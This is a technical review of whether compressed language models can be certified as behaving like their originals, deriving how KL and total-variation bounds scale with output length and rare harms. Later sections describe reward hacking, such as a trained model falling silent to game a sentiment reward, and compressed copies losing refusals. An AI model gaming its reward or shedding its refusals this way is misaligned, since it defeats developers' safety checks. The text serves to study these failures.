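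Comparisons of whole models were more reliable. Every method that returned finite values ranked the six compressed copies correctly, except that the faulty averaging setting tied the two 8-bit copies at zero. At 4 bits, the usual function's error was at most 0.1%. Calculating KL in FP32 from the FP16 logits also fixed the 8-bit averages and the layer ranking, but it was not accurate enough to compare two FP32 runs of the same model, where the true KL is about 10⁻¹⁰. For those comparisons, Yang and colleagues compute KL directly from the logits with a formula that adds only non-negative terms.

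### Exact up to numerical noise

The proof that speculative decoding is exact assumes that the original model gives the same probabilities however the software runs it. In a working system, the output is therefore exact only up to numerical noise, unless the operator fixes the kernels and everything that affects which kernels are used. Speculative decoding itself changes the calculation, because it scores several positions at once while the original model alone would score one. Lossless storage preserves every weight, but a server that decompresses those weights can still produce different text when its traffic changes.

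Any standard that requires identical top tokens has the same problem, because an uncompressed model in BF16 can fail top-1 equivalence with itself. A certificate of exact equivalence has to specify the number format, hardware, software version and batch handling, or allow for the measured noise.

### Using the original's variation as a yardstick

Under Helcig and colleagues' task-lossless standard, a compressed copy passes if its scores stay within the original's run-to-run variation. That variation comes from sampling responses from fixed probabilities, whereas numerical noise slightly changes the probabilities themselves. The standard has the same weakness with either kind of variation.

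Run-to-run variation depends on the size of the test. In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's scores had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on the 30 problems of AIME'24 but only 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. The tests also differ in difficulty, but a score based on 30 problems will nearly always vary more than one based on 500. A rule that accepts any change within one standard deviation would allow a nine-point drop on the smaller test, so a developer could make the standard easier to pass by using fewer problems.

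More seriously, random noise averages out over many responses, but a systematic shift does not. Suppose the original model gives harmful help in 2% of responses and the compressed copy in 3%. On 500 prompts with one response each, the original's measured rate has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, so a result of 3% would not look unusual. Over a million such requests, the original gives about 20,000 harmful responses, with a standard deviation of only 140, and the copy about 30,000.

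Distances between distributions don't distinguish the two cases either. If the probability of "Sure" is 0.02, numerical noise might move it to 0.01 half the time and 0.03 the other half, while compression might move it to 0.03 every time. The total variation distance is 0.01 either way, but only compression raises the average probability. Kaya's comparison of real and shuffled rounding errors showed the same pattern.

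Numerical noise is also not guaranteed to cancel. A server that always runs a prompt with the same kernels and batch shape repeats the same rounding errors, so the errors can average out only across different prompts, if they shift the results in different directions. Du and colleagues observe that two evaluations can differ on individual answers and still produce similar accuracy, which suggests that much of the noise does cancel. But they tested math and code, and a change from FP16 to BF16 could affect refusals differently.

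The original's variation is more useful as a lower limit on the tolerance. A developer can run the original on the test prompts with several batch sizes and types of hardware, compare those runs, and then run the copy under the same conditions. A tolerance smaller than the typical difference between two runs of the original is too strict. The developer should set a separate limit on the average change in harmful responses, based on how much extra harm is acceptable. With enough prompts and repeated runs, a test can detect an average shift much smaller than the variation between single runs.

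## How small per-token differences add up over a long output

Developers usually compare a compressed model with the original token by token, but users read complete responses, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens for some models. A per-token difference that looks negligible can add up until the two models almost never write the same text. Whether they also behave differently depends largely on whether the behavior can go wrong at any point in the response or only at the start.

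### Adding up KL

Write h_t for the prefix before token t. A response's probability is a product of next-token probabilities, so the log ratio for the whole response is a sum:

log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] = Σ_t log [p(y_t | h_t) / q(y_t | h_t)].

Now average both sides over the responses that the original writes. The left side becomes the forward KL between complete responses. Each term on the right becomes the forward KL between the two next-token distributions, averaged over prefixes:

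KL over responses = Σ_t E[KL(p(· | h_t) ‖ q(· | h_t))],

where E is the average over prefixes that the original writes. This chain rule is an exact equality, and Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, use it to study how errors depend on the length of a sequence. Reverse KL follows the same rule, with prefixes that the compressed model writes.

For example, suppose that responses have two tokens and the KL at the first is 0.02 nats. The original opens with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. At the second token, the KL is 0.01 nats after "Sorry" and 0.5 after "Sure". The KL between complete responses is then

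0.02 + 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.079 nats.

If the original opened with "Sure" only once in 1,000 responses, the large difference after "Sure" would add just 0.0005 nats.

### Adding up total variation

Total variation (TV) follows an inequality instead. Imagine a hybrid response in which the original writes the first k tokens and the compressed model writes the rest. Raising k by one changes which model writes a single token. The original still writes everything before that token, and the compressed model still writes everything after it. The distribution over responses therefore moves by at most the average TV at that token. Raising k from zero to T turns the compressed model's responses into the original's, so

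TV over responses ≤ Σ_t E[TV(p(· | h_t), q(· | h_t))],

again with prefixes that the original writes. The right side is also the expected number of rejections that Yin and colleagues derived for speculative decoding.

If TV is at most ε after every prefix, a coupling argument gives a slightly better limit. Coupling means drawing from two distributions together so that the draws agree as often as possible. For one token, the draws can agree with probability 1 − TV, which is at least 1 − ε. While the two responses agree, both models continue the same prefix, so the next token also agrees with probability at least 1 − ε. All T tokens therefore agree with probability at least (1 − ε)^T, and the TV over responses is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

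With ε = 0.01, the per-token agreement probability of 0.99 guarantees only a 37% chance of agreement on all tokens in a 100-token output, and 0.7% in a 500-token output. To guarantee a 95% chance over 500 tokens, the total variation distance would have to stay below about 0.0001 after every prefix.

The earlier example of a compressed model that writes a new token 1% of the time reaches this worst case, but most real differences are probably milder. Suppose the original model picks between two interchangeable words with equal probability at every step, while the compressed model picks the first with probability 0.51 and the second with probability 0.49. TV per token is again 0.01. Over 100 tokens, the original picks the first word about 50 times, give or take 5, and the compressed model picks it about 51 times, so the TV between complete responses is only about 0.08. After 500 tokens, it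 is about 0.18.

KL divergence is about 0.01 nats per token when the compressed model writes new tokens and 0.0002 when it slightly favors one of two common words, so it can be used to distinguish the two cases.

### From total KL to a limit on total variation

Helcig and colleagues' 5.59-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average KL of 0.004 nats per token on ordinary text. If the same average held along the original's own responses, a 500-token response would have a KL of 2 nats. Pinsker's inequality then gives a ceiling of √(2/2) = 1, which says nothing. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality has a ceiling that stays below 1 for any finite KL:

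TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)).

To derive it, let S be the sum of √(p(y) q(y)) over all responses y. This equals the average of exp(½ log(q/p)) over responses that the original writes. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so S is at least exp(−KL/2). Also, p(y) × q(y) is the smaller of the two probabilities times the larger. The smaller ones add up to 1 − TV and the larger ones to 1 + TV, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

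S² ≤ (1 − TV)(1 + TV) = 1 − TV².

Together, these give exp(−KL) ≤ 1 − TV², which rearranges to the inequality above.

| Tokens, at 0.004 nats each | Total KL (nats) | Pinsker's limit on TV | Bretagnolle–Huber limit on TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 2 | None | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 8 | None | 0.9998 |

Pinsker's limit is tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber's up to about 1.6 nats and looser beyond that. But a limit of 0.93 allows the rate of a harmful behavior to rise by up to 93 percentage points, so it is almost useless for certifying safety.

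### Why averages on fixed text don't support these sums

The chain rule gives the total KL divergence over a reply only if the per-token KL is averaged over prefixes that the original model writes in response to the prompts a claim covers. Wikipedia articles contain different prefixes, so a developer can't multiply an average measured on them by the length of a chat reply. If KL is 0.004 nats per token on the articles but 0.02 on the replies, the total for a 500-token reply is 10 nats, not 2.

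To estimate the response-level KL directly, the developer can have the original model write replies to the relevant prompts and score both models on those replies. The estimate is the per-token KL summed over each reply, then averaged across replies. For reverse KL, the compressed model writes the replies.

The formula (1 − ε)^T also requires TV to be at most ε after every prefix, so an average of 0.01 isn't enough. Suppose TV is 0.04 at every token of the replies to a quarter of the prompts, and zero elsewhere. The average is 0.01. Over 100 tokens, the guaranteed agreement is about 75% across all prompts, but only 2% on the affected ones.

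Forward KL also gives little weight to prefixes that mainly the compressed model writes. Language models have a similar problem in training, called exposure bias. They learn to continue text that people wrote, but in use they continue their own. Cundy and Ermon (2023) point out in *SequenceMatch* that training on KL leaves a model's behavior after an unusual prefix essentially undetermined. In their example, a model has a small chance ε of error at each of n steps, and any error produces text that never occurs in the training data. The KL is about nε, but the chance of finishing without an error is (1 − ε)^n. A limit on response-level TV remains valid in such cases because it allows for any behavior once the two models write different text.

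### Differences in wording and in behavior

A large TV between responses may reflect only differences in wording, and numerical noise alone can make the upper limit on TV large. Yang and colleagues measured a KL of 0.0011 nats per token between two ways of running the same uncompressed model. At that rate, a 500-token response has a KL of 0.55 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits TV to 0.52.

The limits are more useful for a behavior that the first few tokens determine. Suppose the first five tokens determine whether a reply is a refusal, so that after any given five-token opening, both models refuse with the same probability. Then only the first five terms of the sum matter. At 0.004 nats each, they total 0.02 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the refusal rate can shift by at most 10 percentage points, however long the reply is. If the developer instead knows that TV is at most 0.01 after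 every prefix, the shift is at most 4.9 points.

This calculation needs the KL of the opening tokens in responses to harmful prompts, which may be well above the average for ordinary text. Its assumption about openings also fails for some models, including Kaya's Qwen2.5-3B. A developer can test the assumption by giving the original and compressed models the same openings and comparing how often they go on to refuse.

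Other behaviors can fail at any step. A model can reveal a private detail, write an insecure line of code or make a false statement late in a long response, so the limit has to include every term. Suppose the original model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a leak at each token, and compression raises this to 3 in 100,000. The chance of a leak then rises from 0.5% to 1.5% in a 500-token response, and from 18% to 45% in a 20,000-token response. The increase adds only 0.00002 to the TV at each token, which is too little to notice in an average.

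### Whether errors have to compound

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that errors in language models compound exponentially. If each token has a chance e of taking the response outside the set of correct answers, and the model can't return, a response of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) cites LeCun among those who have speculated that compounding errors fundamentally limit next-token prediction.

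Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a formal version of this argument. The proof assumes that, while the response is still acceptable, each token has at least some minimum chance of introducing a serious error, and that later tokens never undo an error. The first assumption may fail if errors are judged by meaning, because a paraphrase then doesn't count as an error and many tokens may carry almost no risk. Majumdar also shows that a checker that repairs errors during generation can slow the decline, and expects this to work better for code than for poetry, where quality depends on the whole text. The theorem compares a model's output with correct answers, so it doesn't directly show how far a compressed copy moves from its original.

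Errors accumulate much less if the model can recover from them. If a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step but recovers with probability 0.2 at each later step, it spends about 5% of its time in error (0.01/0.21), however long the response is. Without recovery, it would almost certainly be in error by token 500. Cundy and Ermon trained models with a backspace action that deletes the previous token, and report better text generation and arithmetic than with ordinary training.

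Self-correction works only if the model notices the error and the error can be undone. A model can correct a wrong sum and still give the right answer, but if it reveals a password and then apologizes, the user still has the password. The assumption that errors are permanent is more realistic for many harmful outputs than for math, unless the software hides the faulty text from the user.

An older result comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. The program receives a reward at every step, and in the worst case it loses all the remaining reward after one mistake. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) attributes this worst case to Ross and Bagnell (2010). With a mistake rate of 0.001 per step, the program loses about 5 steps' worth of reward in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. The loss grows roughly with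 the square of the length because a longer task has both more chances for a mistake and more reward to lose after one.

This quadratic growth depends on adding up a reward at every step. If a judge instead gives one verdict on the whole response, harmful or not, the loss is at most one unit, and the worst case grows in proportion to length, as the sum of TVs does. Foster and colleagues also cite results for settings where the program can recover from a mistake after losing only a small, fixed amount of reward. In those settings, the loss grows only in proportion to length, even with a reward at every step, if the program can consult the expert while it learns.

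Foster and colleagues prove that the loss need not grow with length. Their guarantee depends on the number of recorded demonstrations and the range of possible models, not on the number of steps. Roughly, a longer demonstration gives more evidence about the expert, which offsets the extra chances for mistakes. The result assumes that the total reward has a fixed range, that one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly, and that these models are limited enough in complexity to be learnable. Using the same parameters at every step, as language models do, helps meet the last assumption. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap to the expert did not grow with length. Experiments with language generation gave a similar but less clear result.

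Ordinary quantization doesn't meet these conditions. It rounds existing weights and doesn't learn from the original's complete responses, so longer responses don't make the copy more accurate. A model with 4-bit weights also usually can't reproduce the original exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens when no available model matches the target, as when developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. They use squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions over complete sequences:

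H²(p, q) = Σ_y (√p(y) − √q(y))².

Even if some available model is close to the target by this measure, next-token training can produce one whose distance is larger by a factor proportional to the output length. In the worst case, this can provably happen with any training objective that adds up losses token by token. A different estimation method avoids the problem in theory but is impractical to compute.

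Xu and colleagues reach a more favorable result using KL. Given enough data, next-token training finds a model whose sequence KL is close to the lowest any available model can achieve, regardless of length. The two results are compatible because they use different measures. But for a certificate, the total distance matters more than how close it is to the best achievable, and the lowest achievable KL can grow with length.

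### Drift measured in long outputs

Experiments from 2026 show that compression can degrade long outputs much more than short ones, though the effect depends heavily on what the developer compresses and by how much.

Errors in the KV cache can accumulate even if the text stays the same. Developers often test cache quantization by processing a long, fixed text in one pass. During generation, however, the model computes each new token's keys and values from a cache that already contains rounding errors, then rounds those too. *KVarN* (Muller, Bich and colleagues, 2026) imitates this by splitting a fixed text into blocks, rounding the cache after each block and computing the next block from the rounded cache. In Qwen3-4B, errors in the attention layers' outputs accumulated as the text got longer, an effect the one-pass test leaves out.

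On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, KIVI's 2-bit cache lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-14B from 88.9% to 74.6% and lengthened the average output from 3,015 tokens to 4,929. Muller and colleagues found that the largest cache errors came mostly from getting the size of a token's key vector wrong. Their method corrects these sizes. Using the same average number of bits, it scored 88.2% and produced an average of 3,220 tokens.

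Some newer models replace most of the KV cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary of the text that the model updates after every token. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*, show how rounding errors pass through this update. If E_t is the total error after token t and r_t is the new rounding error, then

E_t = A_t E_{t−1} + r_t,

where the matrix A_t never increases the size of the error it multiplies. A single error can therefore only shrink or persist if both versions process the same text. Yao and colleagues injected one rounding error into the state of Qwen3.8-27B and followed it for 7,936 more updates. They then repeated the test after removing the part of the update that corrects the state's own errors. Without this correction, the total squared error in the output was 27 times as large for 6-bit rounding and 19 times as large for 8-bit rounding.

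Repeated errors still accumulate. If each update keeps 99% of the old error and adds a new error of size 1, the total can approach 100, or 1,000 if each update keeps 99.9%. Yao and colleagues rounded the state of Qwen3.8-27B to 6 bits after every token and compared the result with the unrounded model as both read the same text. Over 6,144 updates, rounding increased prediction loss by an average of 0.102 in the first 256 predictions and 2.102 in the last 256. Their own method, which gives more bits to the parts of the state that retain errors longest, increased loss by an average of 0.0011 over the whole run.

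The plain 6-bit version lost far more accuracy on tasks with long answers:

| Precision of the recurrent state, Qwen3.8-27B | Average on six short-answer tasks | Average on seven long-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 87.8% | 80.6% |
| 8 bits, plain rounding | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| 6 bits, plain rounding | 82.5% | 45.0% |
| About 6 bits, STEPQuant | 87.5% | 80.6% |

The long tasks are also different and often harder, so length may not explain the whole gap.

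Compression can also change the length of the output. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes out its reasoning, on 500 competition math problems. Rounding its weights to 3 bits with AWQ cut its accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its average reasoning from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. With 3-bit GPTQ, it scored 71.6% and averaged 6,800 tokens. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits with either method had little effect on accuracy or length.

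To find where the models diverged, Lotfi and colleagues gave the original and the 3-bit AWQ copy identical prefixes and grouped positions by the token the copy chose. KL divergence was highest, on average, at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which often start a new line of reasoning, and lowest at mathematical and formatting tokens. It was also higher where the original was less certain of the next token. The number of problems on which the model found the right answer but didn't settle on it rose from 19 to 139.

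These words normally help a model correct itself, so the result weakens the argument that self-correction will limit the damage from compression. Making 50 such words less likely shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% on average across the models and methods tested, while mostly preserving or improving accuracy. This suggests much of the extra reasoning was unnecessary.

Longer reasoning also matters for safety, because it gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If the chance of a leak stays at 1 in 100,000 per token, lengthening the output from 5,200 tokens to 23,400 raises the chance of at least one leak from 5% to 21%. A comparison on fixed text can't detect this increase, because both models score the same number of tokens.

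### Agents that act on their own outputs

An agent is a system in which a model chooses actions, such as running a command or searching the web, and receives the results as new input. The chain rule still applies if the environment responds in the same way to the same history, whichever model is acting. The probabilities of the environment's responses then cancel in the log ratio, so only the tokens that the model writes contribute to the KL. But an agent that calls its model 50 times and writes 200 tokens per call produces 10,000 of these tokens. At 0.004 nats per token, the total KL is 40 nats, and the Bretagnolle–Huber limit is practically 1.

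The environment can also magnify a small difference. If one changed character in a command makes an agent open or delete the wrong file, its later inputs will differ too. *Mix-Quant* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rounding errors made while a model reads its input, which disturb its internal representation of a fixed text, from those made while it writes. Errors made while writing can change a token, which may produce an invalid command or corrupt code and so change what the agent reads next.

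Their system therefore processes input in a 4-bit format and generates output in BF16. Lu and colleagues report that this largely preserves performance on agent tasks, while using the 4-bit format throughout can reduce it significantly. The output distribution is still not exactly the same as the original model's, because the BF16 model generates from a cache that the 4-bit version produced.

For an agent, a developer may do better to limit the chance of a forbidden action at each decision than to limit the distance between complete records of a task. If that chance is at most a after every history, the chance of at least one forbidden action over N decisions is at most N × a. For example, if a is 0.02%, the chance over 50 decisions is at most 1%. The limit has to hold for histories that the compressed model creates through its own mistakes, so replaying the original's records isn't enough.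 The developer can instead run the compressed model in an isolated test environment, count its forbidden actions, and calculate how likely the original was to make each of the same decisions.

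## Whether a bound on average divergence limits rare harmful outputs

Suppose a developer has shown that a compressed model stays close to its original over complete responses, not just token by token. The rates of common behaviors can then change only slightly. But a well-trained model's worst outputs may be very rare, so a change affecting only a small share of all responses can still make one of those outputs thousands of times more frequent. The developer's choice of distance measure determines how well the result limits such increases.

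### Sorting responses into harmful and harmless

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response to a prompt once in a million attempts, so p(H) = 0.000001. If the total variation (TV) distance between the two models' response distributions for that prompt is at most 0.01, the compressed model's rate q(H) can be as high as 0.010001, which is about one in a hundred, or about 10,000 times the original's rate.

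To find the limit that KL gives, replace each response with a label, "harmful" or "harmless". The chain rule that splits KL by token also applies if the label counts as the first part of the response and the wording as the second:

KL over responses = KL over labels + average KL over wording, given the label.

The last term is never negative, so the KL between labels is at most the KL between responses. This is a case of the data-processing inequality. Applying the same rule to both models' outputs cannot increase the divergence between them. Qamar and colleagues use a similar argument to prove their result about grouping outcomes. When a group contains both outputs that became more likely and outputs that became less likely, the changes partly cancel.

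Write a for p(H) and b for q(H). A limit of 0.01 nats on forward KL then requires

a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ 0.01.

If the original model's probability of a harmful response, a, is one in a million, the compressed model's probability, b, can be as high as 0.00996, which is again about one in a hundred. Forward KL averages over the original's responses, and almost none of those are harmful, so the harmful responses contribute almost nothing to the sum. The harmless responses contribute about ln(1/0.99), or 0.01, because their share falls from almost 1 to about 0.99.

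Reverse KL averages over the compressed model's responses, so a and b change places:

b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) ≤ 0.01.

Now b can be at most 0.00157, or about 1.6 in a thousand. This limit is six times stricter because each harmful response that the copy writes adds the logarithm of a large ratio to the divergence. But it still allows the rate of harmful responses to rise nearly 1,600-fold. A safer original helps only a little, since a logarithm grows slowly. If the original's rate is one in a billion, the copy's can still reach 0.8 in a thousand.

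| Limit over complete responses | Original harmful once in a million | Original harmful once in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| TV of 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Forward KL of 0.01 nats | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Reverse KL of 0.01 nats | 1.6 in 1,000 | 0.8 in 1,000 |
| No response more than e^0.01 times as likely | 1.01 in a million | 1.01 in a billion |

A copy reaches these limits exactly if it changes only how often it gives harmful responses and keeps the relative frequency of wordings within the harmful and harmless groups. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is no better. A value of 0.01, on its scale from 0 to 1, allows about 2 harmful responses in 100.

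Compression studies usually report forward KL, as do Dutta and colleagues, Felicio, and Helcig and colleagues. Forward KL is a sensible choice for questions about ordinary text, and Felicio chose it to measure how compression disturbs the original model's own decisions. But it gives less protection against rare harms than reverse KL does. After any given prefix, a developer can compute reverse KL from the same two next-token distributions with almost no extra computation. To estimate it over complete responses, the developer has to generate those responses with the compressed model.

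### What a likelihood-ratio bound guarantees

The last row of the table is a likelihood-ratio bound. Such a bound also holds for any set of responses, so the rate of harm can rise by at most the stated factor, however rare the harm is and whether or not anyone tested for it.

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses the same bound to prove that a model is unlikely to reproduce parts of copyrighted works in its training data. For each of these works, the paper compares the model with a "safe" model that never had access to that work. It calls the model near access-free if, on every prompt, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as it is under the safe model. The safe model could reproduce a long passage of the work only by an extraordinary coincidence, so a near access-free model will rarely do so either.

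An example from Vyas and colleagues shows why a small total variation distance (TV) is not enough to prevent rare harmful outputs. Two models, each trained on half of the data, have a TV of 0.01 and differ only in that each copies works from its own half in 1% of its outputs. Each model is therefore within 0.01 of one that has never seen the works it copies. Vyas and colleagues combine the two models by giving each output the smaller of its two probabilities and rescaling so that the results sum to 1. Before rescaling, the smaller probabilities sum to 1 − TV, so no output can become more than 1/(1 − TV) times as likely as under either model, which here is about 1.01 times. The copying almost disappears because one of the two models gave it almost no probability.

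They also describe a method that works on finished outputs. The software draws a response from the model and keeps it only if its probability is at most 2^k times its probability under the safe model. Otherwise it draws again. If a share v of draws pass, the method returns any given response with at most 2^k/v times its probability under the safe model. A server could check a compressed model's responses this way, but as with speculative decoding, it would have to run the original model too.

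A bound on each response does not limit the harm that someone can assemble from several responses. Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-free models can still enable verbatim copying. In one construction, a user sends a fixed series of prompts and recovers a few bits of the training data from each answer. In another, a prompt that contains only a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect, makes the model reproduce the work's text. With a compressed model, the factors multiply across a series of responses as they do across tokens.

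Cohen proposes a definition that covers everything a user does with the model. If a user would copy a work with probability at most β had the training data contained nothing derived from that work, the user must copy it with probability at most κ when using the real model. A certificate for compression could similarly require that any user who gets harmful help from the original model in at most a share β of sessions gets it from the compressed model in at most a share κ.

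### Why a ratio bound is hard to get

If compression can raise each next-token probability by a factor of up to e^0.01, or about 1%, a 500-token response can become up to e^5, or about 148, times as likely. A harmful response that the original model gives once in a million attempts could then appear once in about 6,700. Keeping the factor for the whole response below 2 would require limiting the increase for each token to about 0.14%.

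Compressed models are far from this standard. To prove a limit of e^0.01 per token from the logits alone, a developer would have to show that no logit moves by more than 0.005. The typical shift in Helcig and colleagues' compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is 0.09. Even the uncompressed model may fail, because numerical noise that raises a rare token's logit by one BF16 step of 0.125 increases the token's probability by about 13%.

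Sampling from only the 20 most probable tokens can make a finite bound impossible. If compression moves a new token into the top 20, the original model gives that token zero probability, so the ratio of the compressed model's probability to the original's is infinite.

The bound also rules out changes that don't make the model more harmful. A copy violates it if it often uses a polite phrase the original rarely used, or if it gives the same harmful answers equally often but in new words. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum ratio may be too strict for some uses. They suggest allowing small changes to the outputs, measured by something like edit distance, before computing the ratio.

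Testing cannot establish a maximum ratio over all responses. Software can check every token in the vocabulary after one prefix, but there are far too many prefixes to check them all. If the ratio exceeds the limit after one prefix in a million, a test of 10,000 random prefixes will miss every such prefix about 99% of the time. The largest ratio in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

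A sample can support a weaker statement. Suppose the ratio q/p exceeds e^L in at most a share δ of the copy's own responses. Then

q(H) ≤ e^L × p(H) + δ,

because the harmful responses below the cutoff add at most e^L × p(H), and those above it add at most δ. Vyas and colleagues prove a similar result for reverse KL, which requires the log ratio to stay close to its average in all but a share δ of responses. Unfortunately, δ is usually the larger term. With L = 1 and δ = 0.001, the limit is 2.7 in a million plus 1,000 in a million. To protect against one-in-a-million harms, the developer would have to show that δ is itself about one in a million, which takes millions of responses.

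### Measures that leave out improbable tokens

Many measurements exclude improbable tokens. Helcig and colleagues compute both KL divergence and the expected acceptance rate (EAR) over only the original model's ten most probable tokens. They reason that the other tokens have negligible probability, and they consider it an advantage of EAR that near-zero probabilities can't produce large penalties.

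Both measures can miss an increase in rare harms. Suppose the probability of a token that begins a harmful answer rises 1,000-fold, from one in a million to one in a thousand. If the extra probability comes from other tokens outside the top ten, neither measure changes. If it comes from the top ten, EAR falls by only 0.001.

Felicio keeps the top 64 tokens and treats all the others as a single outcome. By the data-processing inequality, this can only lower the measured distance. The effect was small, with the median KL 0.3% larger and the median TV 0.1% larger over the full vocabulary. The shortcut is therefore fine for estimating an average, but because the average barely changes when the improbable tokens are included individually, we can't tell from it what happened to them.

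### What goes wrong when something selects for rare outputs

In other areas of AI, the worst case is a practical concern because a program searches for it. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for limiting such a search. An ordinary goal-seeking program picks the action with the highest expected score, which may be disastrous if the score leaves out something people care about. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It then picks at random from the top 10%, ranked by expected score.

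A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of actions makes no action more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution. This likelihood-ratio bound means that expected harm is at most ten times as high, however harm is measured. With the top 1%, the factor is 100. Taylor shows that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way. MIRI adds that quantilizers depend heavily on the base distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. Ten independent choices with a factor of ten each could make a sequence ten billion times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* later extended the idea to decisions with many steps.

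Developers of language models more often rely on KL divergence. They train a model to maximize a reward, such as a score that predicts which responses people will like. Because the score is imperfect, they penalize the model for moving away from its earlier version. The penalty averages over the new model's outputs. This makes it a reverse KL, the more protective of the two directions.

It can still fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that raising one output from a tiny probability r to a much larger probability α costs about

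α ln(α/r) nats.

Raising an output's rate from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about 0.007 nats of KL divergence. If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that absurdly high scores are not extremely rare, a model can raise its average score by about c by producing outputs that score above some high value t in a fraction c/t of its responses. As t increases, the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. The average score can therefore rise without limit while the real quality of the responses stays the same.

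The formula also shows how much the direction of KL can matter. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model scores highly and found one that Meta's Llama 2-chat would write with a probability of about e^−1340. Producing it in 1% of responses would give a reverse KL of 13.35 nats but a forward KL of only about 0.01 nats.

They also prove that training with a KL penalty can improve quality when errors in the reward are light-tailed and unrelated to real quality. The two open reward models they examined appeared light-tailed, but they doubt that the errors are unrelated to quality.

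*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a different weakness. The earlier version of the model only imitates the people whose behavior the developer trusts, so staying close to it does not guarantee staying close to them. Compressing in stages can cause the same problem. Suppose the original never produces a certain output, while an 8-bit copy and a 4-bit copy made from it both produce it in 0.5% of responses. The two copies can be identical, and the forward KL from the original to the 8-bit copy can be only 0.005 nats, but the reverse KL between the 4-bit copy and the original is infinite. Ratio bounds do carry over because the factors multiply, so a factor of 1.5 followed by a factor of 2 gives at most 3.

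Cohen and colleagues also prove that a TV limit works less well than a KL limit under this kind of training, even if the starting model is perfectly trustworthy. The best strategy within a TV limit raises the probability only of actions that maximize the flawed reward, so if those actions are harmful, all the added probability goes to harmful actions.

In one experiment, the open model Mixtral played a teacher and was rewarded when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply received a middling score of 0.5. With a KL limit of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the trained teacher learned to say nothing, which kept the student silent too. Switching to silence used much of the 20 nats at the start, and staying silent then added very little divergence. When another model compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher 88.7% of the time.

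Making conversations longer under the same limit on total KL lowered the KL per token but did not make the silence less frequent. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total KL instead of KL per token. A total of 20 nats over a 256-token transcript is about 0.08 nats per token. Yang and colleagues measured a higher forward KL, 0.10 nats per token, for an ordinary 4-bit copy.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that again uses the smallest of several probabilities, giving each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people gives it. The leftover probability is the chance that it asks a person for help instead. With high probability, the imitator never makes an action more likely than those people would. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge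 stay unlikely with the imitator in charge. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model.

### Whether compression produces the worst case

People who accept average bounds can answer that these failures all require a process that searches for the bad output, and rounding doesn't maximize a reward. A total variation distance of 0.01 could add 0.01 to the probability of harmful responses only if the rounding errors made those responses more likely and no others, and there is no obvious reason they would.

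In the worst case, every token of a 500-token harmful response becomes 1% more likely, which makes the whole response roughly 150 times as likely. If each token instead becomes 1% more or less likely at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the response's probability typically rises or falls by a factor of about 1.25.

Felicio's measurements give this defense some support. Felicio compared how far compression and random noise in the weights move the gap between the top two tokens, relative to the KL each causes. For quantization, pruning and the other methods tested, the gap moved on average 91.5% to 100.5% as far as it did under noise. Removing layers and rounding the KV cache moved it somewhat less than noise did. The compressed copies also changed far fewer top tokens than the proven limit allows, so the worst case was not typical in this respect.

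This evidence concerns the two most probable tokens on math problems, exam questions, code and encyclopedia text. A rare harmful response may depend on a much less probable token, after a kind of prompt that Felicio didn't test. The comparison also averages over positions, so errors that look random overall can still shift outputs consistently in one direction on requests that should be refused. Kaya found such a shift in two small models by comparing real and shuffled rounding errors. Noise that cancels out is an even less plausible explanation for Kadadekar's copies that lost most of their refusals.

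Compression errors are also partly systematic. GPTQ fits its rounding to a sample of text, so larger errors can remain on inputs unlike that sample, which may include harmful requests. This may explain why some compressed models refuse less often, but Kaya's GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original.

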